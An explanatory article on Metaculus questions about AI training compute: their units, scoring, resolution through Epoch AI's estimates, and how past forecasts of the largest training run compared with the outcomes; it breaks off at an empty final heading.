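# Metaculus forecasts of AI training compute, hardware and spending

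## What Metaculus asks about AI compute and how its forecasts work

Metaculus is a forecasting website where volunteers assign probabilities to future events and earn scores once the outcomes are known. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started it. Users state their probabilities directly instead of trading as they would in a prediction market, and Metaculus combines them into one forecast. Since January 2019, users have forecast how much computation, or "compute", developers will use to train AI systems. Later questions cover chips, training costs and investment.

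In one question from this collection, *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*, Metaculus asked forecasters to estimate the size of the largest AI training run in history as of several dates, including January 14, 2022. For that date, 43 people entered forecasts. Their combined forecast had a median of 16,980 petaFLOP/s-days (defined below), with a 50% chance of a value between 7,718 and 37,330 and a 0.8% chance of one above a million. Metaculus resolved the question at 13,542, about 20% below the median and within the middle half of the forecast. The combined forecast received a baseline score of 26.7 and a peer score of 24.5. Both are positive, which means it did better than a forecast made with no knowledge and better than the typical forecaster in the group.

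Compute is worth forecasting because it is easier to count than talent or ideas and tracks what AI systems can do. *AI scaling*, by Epoch AI, whose estimates settle many of these questions, reports that training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes a 2018 OpenAI analysis, which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold, whereas the 18-month doubling of Moore's law would have given a factor of 12. Compute is now also used to set legal thresholds, at 10²⁵ operations in the EU AI Act and 10²⁶ in the US AI Diffusion Framework. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will have crossed the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

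### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures speed.

The older Metaculus questions use a unit that OpenAI's 2018 analysis made familiar, the petaFLOP/s-day (the question's title spells it "petaFLOPS-days"). It is the work a machine does if it performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one petaFLOP/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer questions use plain FLOP, and comparing the two takes one multiplication. The record that Metaculus accepted for February 2023, for instance, was 31,713 petaFLOP/s-days:

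31,713 × 8.64 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The same conversion gives about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the January 2022 answer. The top of that question's range, one million petaFLOP/s-days, equals 8.64 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well above the EU's threshold and just below the American one.

Even with a fixed unit, the total depends on which operations are counted. OpenAI counted additions and multiplications separately and ignored numerical precision, and the early Metaculus questions used the same method. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can record more FLOP on the same hardware in the same time. The count also covered only the training of one particular system, excluding the search for a good architecture and the trial runs used to tune settings, which can add a lot to the total compute.

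Questions about hardware need a different measure, because they concern how fast a stock of chips can compute rather than how many operations it performs in total. Recent ones use H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the computing capacity in question. The H100 is a data-center processor from 2022 with a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. One H100 running at its peak for a day would do about one petaFLOP/s-day of work, though chips in real training runs fall well short of their peak.

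### Where the questions appeared

An early compute question, Metaculus' *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019), dates from January 17, 2019. It set a threshold of about 6.02 × 10²³ operations, or some 6,970 petaFLOP/s-days, to be reached by the end of that year. The 68 forecasters gave it a 70% probability, and it resolved No. A yes-or-no question like this yields one probability for one threshold, so the 70% doesn't show whether forecasters expected a run that barely passed the threshold or one ten times larger.

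Metaculus also ran a separate subdomain for AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) dates the subdomain's questions to late 2019 and early 2020, though a few must be older, since one concerned the largest training run that anyone would publish by mid-2019. The forecasters were a mix of top Metaculus performers and AI safety experts. The subdomain added questions about the trend itself. One was whether, by 2024, there would be a two-year period in which the compute record failed to double, and others set the threshold at eightfold and thirty-two-fold growth.

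Metaculus then ran the Forecasting AI Progress tournament, which included the January 2022 question, from December 9, 2020 to May 1, 2023. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) describes short-, medium- and long-term rounds of about 30 questions each. Prieto counted 111 questions in all, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Compute was one of four categories, alongside benchmark results, counts of research papers and economic indicators. The tournament widened the range of compute questions to include the world's ranked supercomputers and graphics chip performance per dollar, as well as the largest training run.

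Metaculus' standing collection on the subject, *AI Training and Compute*, has 23 questions on the cost and availability of compute and on the size and architecture of models. Some of them predate the tournament. Barnett (2020) posed one of these, *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026*, in February 2020 (parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets). It resolved Yes in March 2022, with the crowd forecast at 90%. A companion question with the same threshold counts only dense models, which use every parameter to process every input, and forecasters gave it 15%. The gap shows why architecture belongs in a series about compute. A sparse model can have a vast number of parameters and use only a few of them at a time, so its size is a poor guide to how much compute it uses.

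In June 2025 Metaculus opened a series on *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors in which AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027. The series includes questions on compute, AI capabilities, the race between the US and China, and government oversight. The compute questions can be used to test the scenario against events.

### Ranges, open bounds and logarithmic scales

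Most of the compute questions have numerical answers, which forecasters predict with a probability distribution. On the site, they build the distribution from up to five bell-like curves, shaping each with sliders and giving it a weight.

The question writer sets a range, and each end can be closed or open. Forecasters can't place probability beyond a closed end, which suits a vote share that must fall between 0 and 100. Compute has no natural upper limit, so the January 2022 question left its upper end open at a million, and the 0.8% lies above that. Metaculus' *How large will the largest cluster used to train an AI model* is open at both ends, 15,000 and 300,000 chips.

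An open bound lets a question resolve even when the outcome falls outside its range, but the resolution records only that the outcome exceeded the bound, not by how much. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site then scores the forecast as a yes-or-no question, using the total probability the forecaster placed beyond the bound. Two forecasters who placed the same probability there would get the same score, even if one expected a run of two million petaFLOP/s-days and the other expected two billion.

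Within the range, the axis for compute is usually logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios. The step from 1,000 to 10,000 takes up as much room as the step from 100,000 to a million. In the January 2022 forecast, each quartile is a factor of about 2.2 from the median, as one would expect from people who think about compute in doublings. In absolute terms the forecast is lopsided, with the lower quartile 9,262 below the median and the upper quartile 20,350 above it.

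Some forecasts cover too wide a range to show clearly without a logarithmic scale. Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%* concerns the largest training run before gross world product first grows by more than 30% in a year. At one point the crowd's range ran from 4.1 × 10²⁸ to 1.1 × 10³⁹ FLOP, a ratio of about 27 billion. A linear scale would squeeze nearly all of that disagreement into the left edge of the chart.

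### Groups, aggregates and resolution

The maximum-compute question is a group question, which puts several dates on one page and gives each date its own forecast, answer and score. Forecasters can skip dates, which is why 75 people forecast on the group but only 43 on the January 2022 part. Metaculus stopped taking forecasts on the group in March 2025, and the last date is due to resolve at the end of 2030. The record can only rise, so a consistent forecaster never gives a later date a lower number. Seeing the dates together makes it easier to spot inconsistent forecasts and to widen the forecasts for later dates, but the scoring requires neither consistency nor widening because it treats each date independently.

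Metaculus has combined individual forecasts in two ways. The public community prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus hides it for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't anchor later ones, and excludes bots from it by default. The Metaculus prediction used a model to weight and recalibrate each user's forecasts, to try to beat the best individual forecasters. Metaculus deprecated it in November 2024.

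The extra steps in the Metaculus prediction made little difference on average. For questions that resolved in 2021, it had a Brier score (a squared-error measure on which lower is better) of 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction. On the January 2022 compute question, the Metaculus prediction had a median of 16,229 when forecasting closed, with quartiles of 8,407 and 31,621. It was slightly narrower than the community prediction and centered in nearly the same place. Anyone comparing published accuracy figures still has to check which of the two predictions they describe.

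Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question. They can enter a value, declare the result out of bounds, or mark the question "ambiguous" or "annulled". "Ambiguous" means that nobody can establish the truth well enough. This is a risk for questions about training compute, because developers often don't disclose the figure and the answer then depends on an outside estimate. "Annulled", an option since April 2023, means that the facts are clear but the question failed, for example because one of its assumptions turned out to be false. Neither outcome produces a score, so the accuracy record excludes these questions.

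### Scores

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This makes the scoring rule "proper", meaning that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting their true beliefs. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely can expect 28 baseline points from forecasting 80% but only 21 from forecasting 90%, because a miss loses many more points at 90%.

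For a number on a continuous scale, any exact value has probability zero, so the rule uses probability density, the height of the forecast curve at the outcome. The older log score, which appears in most studies of the tournament era, compares that height with the height of a flat forecast:

$$\text{log score} = \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{u(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the outcome, $p(x)$ is the density the forecast gave it, and $u(x)$ is the density from a flat forecast, which is spread evenly over the range (evenly in ratios, if the axis is logarithmic). Prieto explains that the score is the number of bits of information the forecast carried beyond the flat one. Each extra point means twice as much density on the outcome, and a negative score means the flat forecast would have done better. The Metaculus prediction for January 2022 scored 0.87, so it put $2^{0.87} \approx 1.8$ times as much density on the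 true value as a flat forecast would have.

Whether a forecast beats the flat one depends partly on chance and on the width of the question's range. Peter Mühlbacher, who works for Metaculus, pointed out in reply to Prieto that someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice still does worse than the flat forecast on one throw in three, when the sum is 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 or 12. Widening the range to include absurd values makes the flat forecast worse and improves everyone else's score.

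In November 2023 Metaculus replaced its old points system, which had mixed absolute and relative performance, with two separate scores. The baseline score keeps the comparison with a flat forecast. For continuous questions Metaculus defines it as

$$\text{baseline score} = 100 \times \frac{\ln p(x) - \ln b}{2}$$

where $b$ is the flat density: 1 if both bounds are closed, 0.95 if one is open and 0.9 if both are, because the flat forecast sets aside 5% for each open end. The peer score swaps the flat forecast for the other participants:

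$$\text{peer score} = 100 \times \left(\ln p(x) - \ln \text{GM}\right)$$

with GM the geometric mean of the densities that everyone else gave to the outcome. Across the individual forecasters on a question, peer scores sum to zero. The community prediction usually comes out positive, because a median is less noisy than most of the forecasts that feed it.

A forecaster can do well on one score and badly on the other. On an easy question, everyone may get a high baseline score even though half of them have negative peer scores. If the outcome surprised everyone, the least wrong forecaster can get a good peer score with a baseline score below zero. The scales also differ, because only the baseline formula divides by two. In the January 2022 example, the baseline score of 26.7 corresponds to about 1.7 times the flat density, while the peer score of 24.5 corresponds to only about 1.3 times the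 typical participant's density.

Both of the newer scores are averages over the life of a question. Each forecast counts for as long as it stands, and the time before a person's first forecast counts as zero, which rewards forecasting early. Prieto's log scores use only the forecast standing when the question closed. Converting one kind of score into the other requires the full history of the forecast. Metaculus also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the score on any single question.

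## How Epoch AI's estimates decide the answers

Developers of large AI models rarely say how much compute they used. In mid-2025 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that began in 2021, listed 33 models that had probably taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It credited the figure directly to the developer's announcement for only one of them, Inflection-2. Eight, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no figure. An outsider therefore usually has to work out the answer to a question about the largest training run, and for many questions Epoch AI does so.

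### From a chart to a database

Early Metaculus questions used the method from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute". OpenAI's staff chose results that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and gave enough detail to estimate that compute. They confirmed most of the figures with the researchers who had trained the models and aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three.

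OpenAI's estimates were accurate enough to show a steep rise in training compute, but its chart covered only selected results, and the selection can affect the trend. OpenAI's doubling time of about 3.4 months is a factor of about 11.5 per year. The background to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question on another forecasting platform, cites a 2022 analysis of a broader set of models. That analysis put the doubling time at about six months for 2012 to 2022, or a factor of four per year. The two studies cover different periods as well as different models, so selection may explain only part of the gap.

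Questions about future years also need a list that someone keeps up to date. Epoch AI maintains a list of more than 3,700 models, going back to 1950, that anyone can download for free. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) introduced a dataset of the largest ones in *Tracking large-scale AI models*. They found 81 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 86 that might be above it but lacked confirmed details. They searched benchmark leaderboards and model repositories, and ran web searches in 15 languages other than English.

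The wording of the questions also changed. The older group question on Metaculus concerns the maximum compute "ever used in training an AI experiment", while a newer one concerns the "highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used in large AI training runs". The word "estimated" means that forecasters are predicting the published estimate.

### Counting operations and counting hardware

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the part of its documentation that sets out the methods, gives two main ways to estimate training compute when a developer doesn't report it. The first is to count the operations. For a dense language model this comes down to

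$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $C$ is training compute in FLOP, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. If the developer runs through the data twice, each token counts twice.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes two, because the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total. Training then works backward through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much work, or four more operations. For a sparse model, $N$ counts only the parameters used for each token. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

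The second method starts from the hardware:

$$C \approx \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization}$$

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. In large training runs it is typically 30% to 50%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch's worked example is iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's image model ImageGPT. Training it took roughly 2,500 days of work by Nvidia V100 chips. At a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and a utilization of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch assumed the utilization. It also assumed 16-bit arithmetic, because OpenAI hadn't stated the number format, which determines the peak speed. Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, since that avoids guessing the utilization.

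OpenAI's 2018 appendix has several models worked out both ways. One is Neural Architecture Search, a project that trained 12,800 small image networks to find a good design. (The search was itself the result, so OpenAI counted all of it.) Each network went through 50,000 images 50 times, at 10 billion multiply-and-add pairs per image:

12,800 × 50,000 × 50 × 10¹⁰ × 6 ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 22 petaFLOP/s-days

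The project also used 800 Nvidia K40 chips for 28 days. With a peak of 4.2 × 10¹² operations per second and an assumed utilization of 33%, the hardware method gives

800 × 28 × 86,400 × 4.2 × 10¹² × 0.33 ≈ 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 31 petaFLOP/s-days

The hardware estimate is about 40% higher. This is the widest gap among the five systems for which OpenAI published both figures, in petaFLOP/s-days:

| System | Counting operations | Counting hardware | Hardware ÷ operations |
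|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.07 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.09 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.22 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 | 1.41 |

Two of these figures don't follow from the inputs listed beside them. The inputs for Seq2Seq's operations multiply to about 0.13, and those for VGG's hardware to about 0.10. Both errors are well within OpenAI's stated margin of a factor of two to three, but they show that a published estimate can contain arithmetic errors as well as uncertain assumptions.

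These systems are easy to estimate because their papers gave enough detail for both methods. GPT-4 is harder, and Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time.

When even that much is missing, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. It takes models whose compute it knows and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then finds the compute that would match the undocumented model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks. To check the method, Epoch AI left out the known models one at a time and estimated each one's compute from the rest. The average error was a factor of 2.2. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times its true value.

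The method works worst for the newest models. Developers keep getting better results from the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models overstates how much compute a new one needed for training. Reasoning models also use extra compute while answering, which raises their scores without extra training. For these reasons Epoch gave no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, o1 or o3, though it judged that all three were probably trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

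### Error bars, inclusion rules and revisions

Epoch labels its records by how uncertain they are. A "Confident" value should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 31, each with 90% confidence. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the labels have had this definition since June 2024. Each label reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more certain than its label suggests.

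The documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" estimate. Taken literally, the label allows anything from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The lower end is well under the EU's legal threshold of 10²⁵, and the upper end is above every estimate in the mid-2025 list.

For some entries, Epoch has to pick a single number from a range. Anthropic said only that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch converted that into a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and entered 3.4 × 10²⁵, close to the middle on a logarithmic scale. For Claude Opus 4, it considered 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ likely and entered 1.5 × 10²⁶. Opus 4 would therefore count as exceeding the threshold in a yes-or-no question set at 10²⁶, although the range starts at half that amount.

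Inclusion rules matter most for questions about how many models pass a threshold. Epoch's best-known dataset covers "notable" models. A model qualifies with more than 1,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million, significant use, state-of-the-art performance or historical importance. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP, of which only 156 were notable, so the choice of dataset changes the answer by about a factor of two. Missing compute estimates lower the count further, as only 44 of 70 notable base models from 2023 had an estimate.

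The same report counts training runs, so it treats the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. For an individual model, the main compute figure includes the compute used to train any pretrained model that the developer built on. Compute for later fine-tuning goes in a separate column, so a question writer who wants the total of both has to specify that.

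Epoch also revises its numbers. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* invites readers to report mistakes, and each entry has notes on how Epoch reached the estimate. Some figures are provisional, such as the one for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training when Epoch published the list. Others depend on Epoch's estimates for other models. The developer of Inflection-2.5 said it had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which by Epoch's estimate of GPT-4 would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch entered 10²⁵ instead, because the model outperformed Inflection-2, which had used that much. If Epoch raised its GPT-4 estimate by half, the 40% would come to about 1.3 × 10²⁵, and Epoch would need to review the entry.

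Metaculus's past resolutions can stop matching the current data. One date in the maximum-compute group resolved at about 321,000 petaFLOP/s-days, or 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In Epoch's mid-2025 list, the estimated record rises from 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 to 2.2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 Turbo and then to 5.0 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so resolving the question from that list would give a different answer, whichever date it was for.

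### Rules on two other platforms

The RAND Forecasting Initiative has one of the most explicit sets of rules for deciding answers. Its question, which opened in September 2025, is whether a US organization and, separately, a non-US organization will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 1, 2027. The developer's own figure takes priority over Epoch's estimate. If Epoch stops publishing estimates, the organizers will consult experts or other research groups.

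If a developer releases a model without a compute figure, the organizers wait for Epoch's estimate. If the model qualifies, they resolve the question as of the model's publication date and don't score forecasts made after that, so nobody gains by updating during the wait. They ignore Epoch's confidence labels, so a "Speculative" estimate counts as much as a "Confident" one.

They will also void the question if later information shows that a model published before the question opened had already passed 10²⁷ FLOP. This could happen, because Epoch put the largest model at the time, xAI's Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and labelled the estimate "Confident", which still allows for a true figure of up to 1.5 × 10²⁷.

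Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, handles revisions more simply. Its question *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier* (2025) concerns the planned power capacity of the largest data center announced for the US. The organizers will take the answer from Epoch's data center table at about 5 p.m. Eastern time on that date and ignore any later corrections. When the question opened, the largest was a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, with 3,328 megawatts planned by 2027.

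### Forecasting the tracker as well as the world

When a question resolves from Epoch's data, a forecaster has to predict the size of the training run and also whether the developer will reveal the model in time, whether Epoch will find it and publish an estimate, and which side of any threshold the estimate will fall on.

The delay before a model becomes public can change an answer a great deal. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a few weeks too late for the question about February 2023, which resolved at about an eighth of Epoch's current estimate for GPT-4. The search for new models adds further delay, and Rahman and colleagues aimed to find each one within three months of its release. Developers may also keep large models secret, and Rahman and colleagues had no estimate of how many such models exist. Epoch thinks the very largest models usually become public, so secrecy probably delays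 the record more often than it hides it permanently.

Estimation error matters most near a threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and says nothing about it, while a question has a threshold of 10²⁷. Suppose also that Epoch's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and that its estimate falls within a factor of 3 of the truth 90% of the time. The standard deviation is then $\log_{10} 3 / 1.645 \approx 0.29$, and the chance that the estimate wrongly passes the threshold is

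$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\log_{10}(10/8)}{0.29}\right) \approx 0.37$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. So even a forecaster who somehow knew the true figure should give about 37% to Yes. If Epoch could only get within a factor of 10, the chance would be about 44%.

Errors in Epoch's estimates also affect questions about the record. When several models are close in size, the highest estimate is likely to be too high, so the recorded maximum tends to exceed the true one, at least until Epoch corrects it. Undisclosed runs have the opposite effect, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

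### Should forecasters rely on Epoch?

Epoch publishes its formulas, worked examples and reasoning for individual models, so anyone can redo its calculations. It also applies the same rules to every developer. If it overestimates compute by a constant factor, the error cancels out when forecasters calculate how fast compute is growing.

The alternatives to Epoch's estimates are worse. Question writers could accept only developers' own figures, but that would exclude most recent frontier models. They could let each question's administrator make an estimate, but the methods would then differ between questions. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also uses Epoch's data and says that no more comprehensive public dataset was known.

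However, a single mistake by Epoch can affect many questions at once. If Epoch's estimate for one frontier model is too high, it can change the record on Metaculus, make a question on another platform resolve Yes and shift the trend that forecasters use for next year's predictions. Ten questions that resolve from the same few estimates are also much weaker evidence of forecasting skill than ten independent ones. The RAND question's rules cover what happens if Epoch stops publishing, but not what happens if it publishes a wrong number.

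Epoch also forecasts some of the quantities it measures. Its 2025 report projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Forecasters can therefore look up what Epoch expects, though this doesn't suggest any bias in its estimates.

Losing the error bars matters more for accuracy scores. The January 2022 answer, 13,542 petaFLOP/s-days, was well inside the middle half of the crowd's forecast. If the true figure had been three times higher (40,626) or three times lower (4,514), it would have been outside that range. Epoch would still label an estimate with that much error "Confident", yet the error is enough to turn a good forecast into a mediocre one. Epoch's estimates are reliable enough to show whether the crowd was off by a factor of ten, but not whether it was off by a factor of two.

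### Two questions with doubtful measures

Some questions used a different judge or measure, with worse results. Metaculus opened *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) in February 2024. The question was whether the government would find, before 2026, that a model had taken at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The 31 forecasters gave this a 90% chance. Metaculus annulled the question on January 20, 2025.

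The same threshold appears in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. Under the order (Federal Register, 2023), the Secretary of Commerce was to define which models could help with cyberattacks. Until then, a model counted if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and was trained on a sufficiently powerful cluster in a single data center. The order gave the government a reason to judge whether a model had passed the threshold.

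President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). Metaculus annulled the question the same day, very probably because of the revocation. The evidence for this is the timing and the shared threshold, not a statement from Metaculus.

Metaculus doesn't score annulled questions, so forecasters who expected a revocation to end in annulment had no reason to lower their forecasts to account for one. The 90% is therefore best read as a forecast of what would happen if the order survived.

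A question that used Epoch's estimates would have had an answer within weeks. In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch estimated was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch's estimate is 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so Grok-3 would pass the threshold even if Epoch had overestimated its training compute by a factor of three or four.

The second case is Barnett's question on whether anyone would train a model with 100 trillion parameters before 2026. It drew 203 forecasters and resolved Yes on March 28, 2022, probably because of BaGuaLu, a system for training very large models on the New Generation Sunway, a Chinese supercomputer. Ma, He and colleagues (2022) presented *BaGuaLu* at a conference in Seoul that began five days after the question resolved. The link is circumstantial, but the dates are close and BaGuaLu's 174 trillion parameters exceed the question's threshold.

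It is doubtful that the team fully trained a model of that size. The Decoder reported that they trained one with 1.93 trillion parameters in an initial test and showed that their software could handle models with 14.5 trillion and 174 trillion, but the South China Morning Post wrote that they had trained the 174-trillion-parameter model. If The Decoder's account is right, the Yes answer is based on a demonstration that such training was possible. BaGuaLu's largest models were also sparse, so training them takes much less compute than training dense models with as many parameters.

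Metaculus asked the companion question, *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters*, in January 2023. At one point its 35 forecasters put the chance at 28%. The formula for dense models shows why they were more doubtful. Training a model with 100 trillion parameters on just one trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹⁴ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Epoch's estimate for Grok-3 two years later.

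## Forecasts of the largest training run

At the start of 2019, the recent trend implied that a training run should already have used Avogadro's number of operations, or 6,970 petaFLOP/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind announced in late 2017, had taken about 1,800. If the record had kept doubling every 3.5 months, the doubling time that AI Impacts quotes, it would have passed the threshold in mid-2018 and reached about 250,000 petaFLOP/s-days by the end of 2019. The crowd's 70% looks cautious compared with that trend.

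Metaculus took forecasts until March 15, 2019 and resolved the question as No in February 2020. The record at the end of 2019 was therefore below 6,970 petaFLOP/s-days, less than 1/36 of what the trend implied. Even GPT-3, a language model OpenAI announced in mid-2020, used 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days, according to Jones, who writes about computing on the blog *The Shape of Code*. That is about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or half of Avogadro's number.

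### A 2019 workshop on the trend

A group of forecasters met online for about an hour in 2019 to discuss whether the trend would last. They worked on the AI subdomain's three trend questions about whether the compute record would fail to grow 2-, 8- or 32-fold in some two-year interval by 2024. A high probability meant the forecaster expected a slowdown. They wrote down first estimates, spent half an hour adding arguments to a shared document, discussed the most popular ones and then revised their estimates.

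To estimate a base rate, one participant looked at the five overlapping two-year periods between 2012 and 2018. The record for training compute had at least doubled in four of them, grown tenfold in three and grown 32-fold in one or two. It didn't double in the remaining period, even though compute grew 300,000-fold overall. A few very large projects had produced most of the growth.

Those figures are for a single interval, but the questions were about whether any interval would fall short. Another participant noticed the difference, but nobody calculated its effect. A rough correction is to treat the five years to 2024 as 2.5 independent intervals. If 80% of intervals contain a doubling, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.8^2.5, or about 43%. The table compares the corrected base rates with the first estimates of the participants who gave single numbers.

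| Growth over two years | Equivalent per year | Participants' estimates of a shortfall | Median | Corrected base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.4× | 10–30% | 20% | 43% |
| 8× | 2.8× | 40–60% | 50% | 72% (for 10×) |
| 32× | 5.7× | 60–90% | 80% | 90–98% |

The participants were more confident that the trend would continue than their own base rates justified. Those base rates are weak evidence, though, because they rest on five overlapping periods and a crude assumption of independence. Participants barely changed their forecasts after the discussion. One, for example, went from 20%, 60% and 85% to 25%, 60% and 90%.

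To look beyond base rates, the group split growth in compute into the price of hardware and developers' willingness to spend. One participant assumed by default that each would improve twofold per year, so compute would grow 4× a year and 16× in two years. Because 16× is between the two questions' thresholds, that participant gave a 40% chance that growth would fall short of 8× and a 60% chance that it would fall short of 32×.

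The total was a good guess, since Epoch AI later measured growth of 4× to 5× a year. The split between spending and hardware was less accurate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that chip performance per dollar has grown by 1.49× a year since 2023 and that training costs are rising by 3.5× a year. Together these rates imply compute growth of about 5.2× a year, with higher spending contributing far more than cheaper hardware.

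The participants disagreed most about what could change either factor. One thought that optical chips might be 10 to 1,000 times more cost-effective within about three years, and at least one other shifted toward faster growth after hearing this. Epoch AI's price figures show no such jump. Another participant expected the trend to slow, but said that AI experiments with large economic value would be a reason to reconsider. Economic value turned out to be the more useful indicator. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, by Epoch's count.

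One participant in the discussion listed AlphaGo Zero at 1.8 petaFLOP/s-days and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, at 10 to 25, but both figures should have been in thousands. OpenAI's 2018 analysis put the image model AlexNet at 0.0054 petaFLOP/s-days, and 300,000 times that is about 1,600, which is close to 1,800.

Even with the right units, the AlphaStar estimate was probably much too high. If AlphaStar had used 10,000 petaFLOP/s-days or more, the Avogadro question would have resolved Yes in the month it opened. A spring 2019 comment, which the participants quoted, started from an estimate of 28,000 for AlphaStar and projected a record above 200,000 by July 2020. Metaculus accepted 13,542 as the record for January 2022. Since a record can't fall, the projection was at least 15 times too high.

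The same resolutions can be used to infer answers to some of the trend questions. The record was at least 1,800 at the start of 2020 and at most 13,542 at the start of 2022, so it grew by no more than 7.5×. On these figures, the answer to both the 8× and the 32× question is Yes, though Metaculus's official answers could rest on different estimates. The figures are too imprecise to answer the 2× question, because the record at the end of 2019 was between 1,800 and 6,970 and may or may not have doubled since late 2017.

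### January 2022 and February 2023

By the time Metaculus opened the group question on maximum compute in January 2021, forecasters had largely stopped expecting the 3.5-month doubling to continue. The table shows the Metaculus prediction for the first two dates, in petaFLOP/s-days with FLOP in brackets.

| Date | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 8,407 (7.3 × 10²³) | 16,229 (1.4 × 10²⁴) | 31,621 (2.7 × 10²⁴) | 13,542 (1.2 × 10²⁴) |
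| February 2023 | 26,933 (2.3 × 10²⁴) | 57,278 (4.9 × 10²⁴) | 116,672 (1.0 × 10²⁵) | 31,713 (2.7 × 10²⁴) |

Both results were inside the interquartile range, but the median forecast was 20% too high for January 2022 and 81% too high for February 2023. The second forecast was harder because the 31 participants made it about 22 months ahead, in April 2021.

The two medians imply growth of roughly 2.5× to 2.8× a year from GPT-3. Forecasters had cut their expected growth rate to about a quarter of the old trend, which was about 11× a year. The record still grew more slowly than they expected, by about 2.2× a year from GPT-3 to February 2023.

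### GPT-4 and the date that counts

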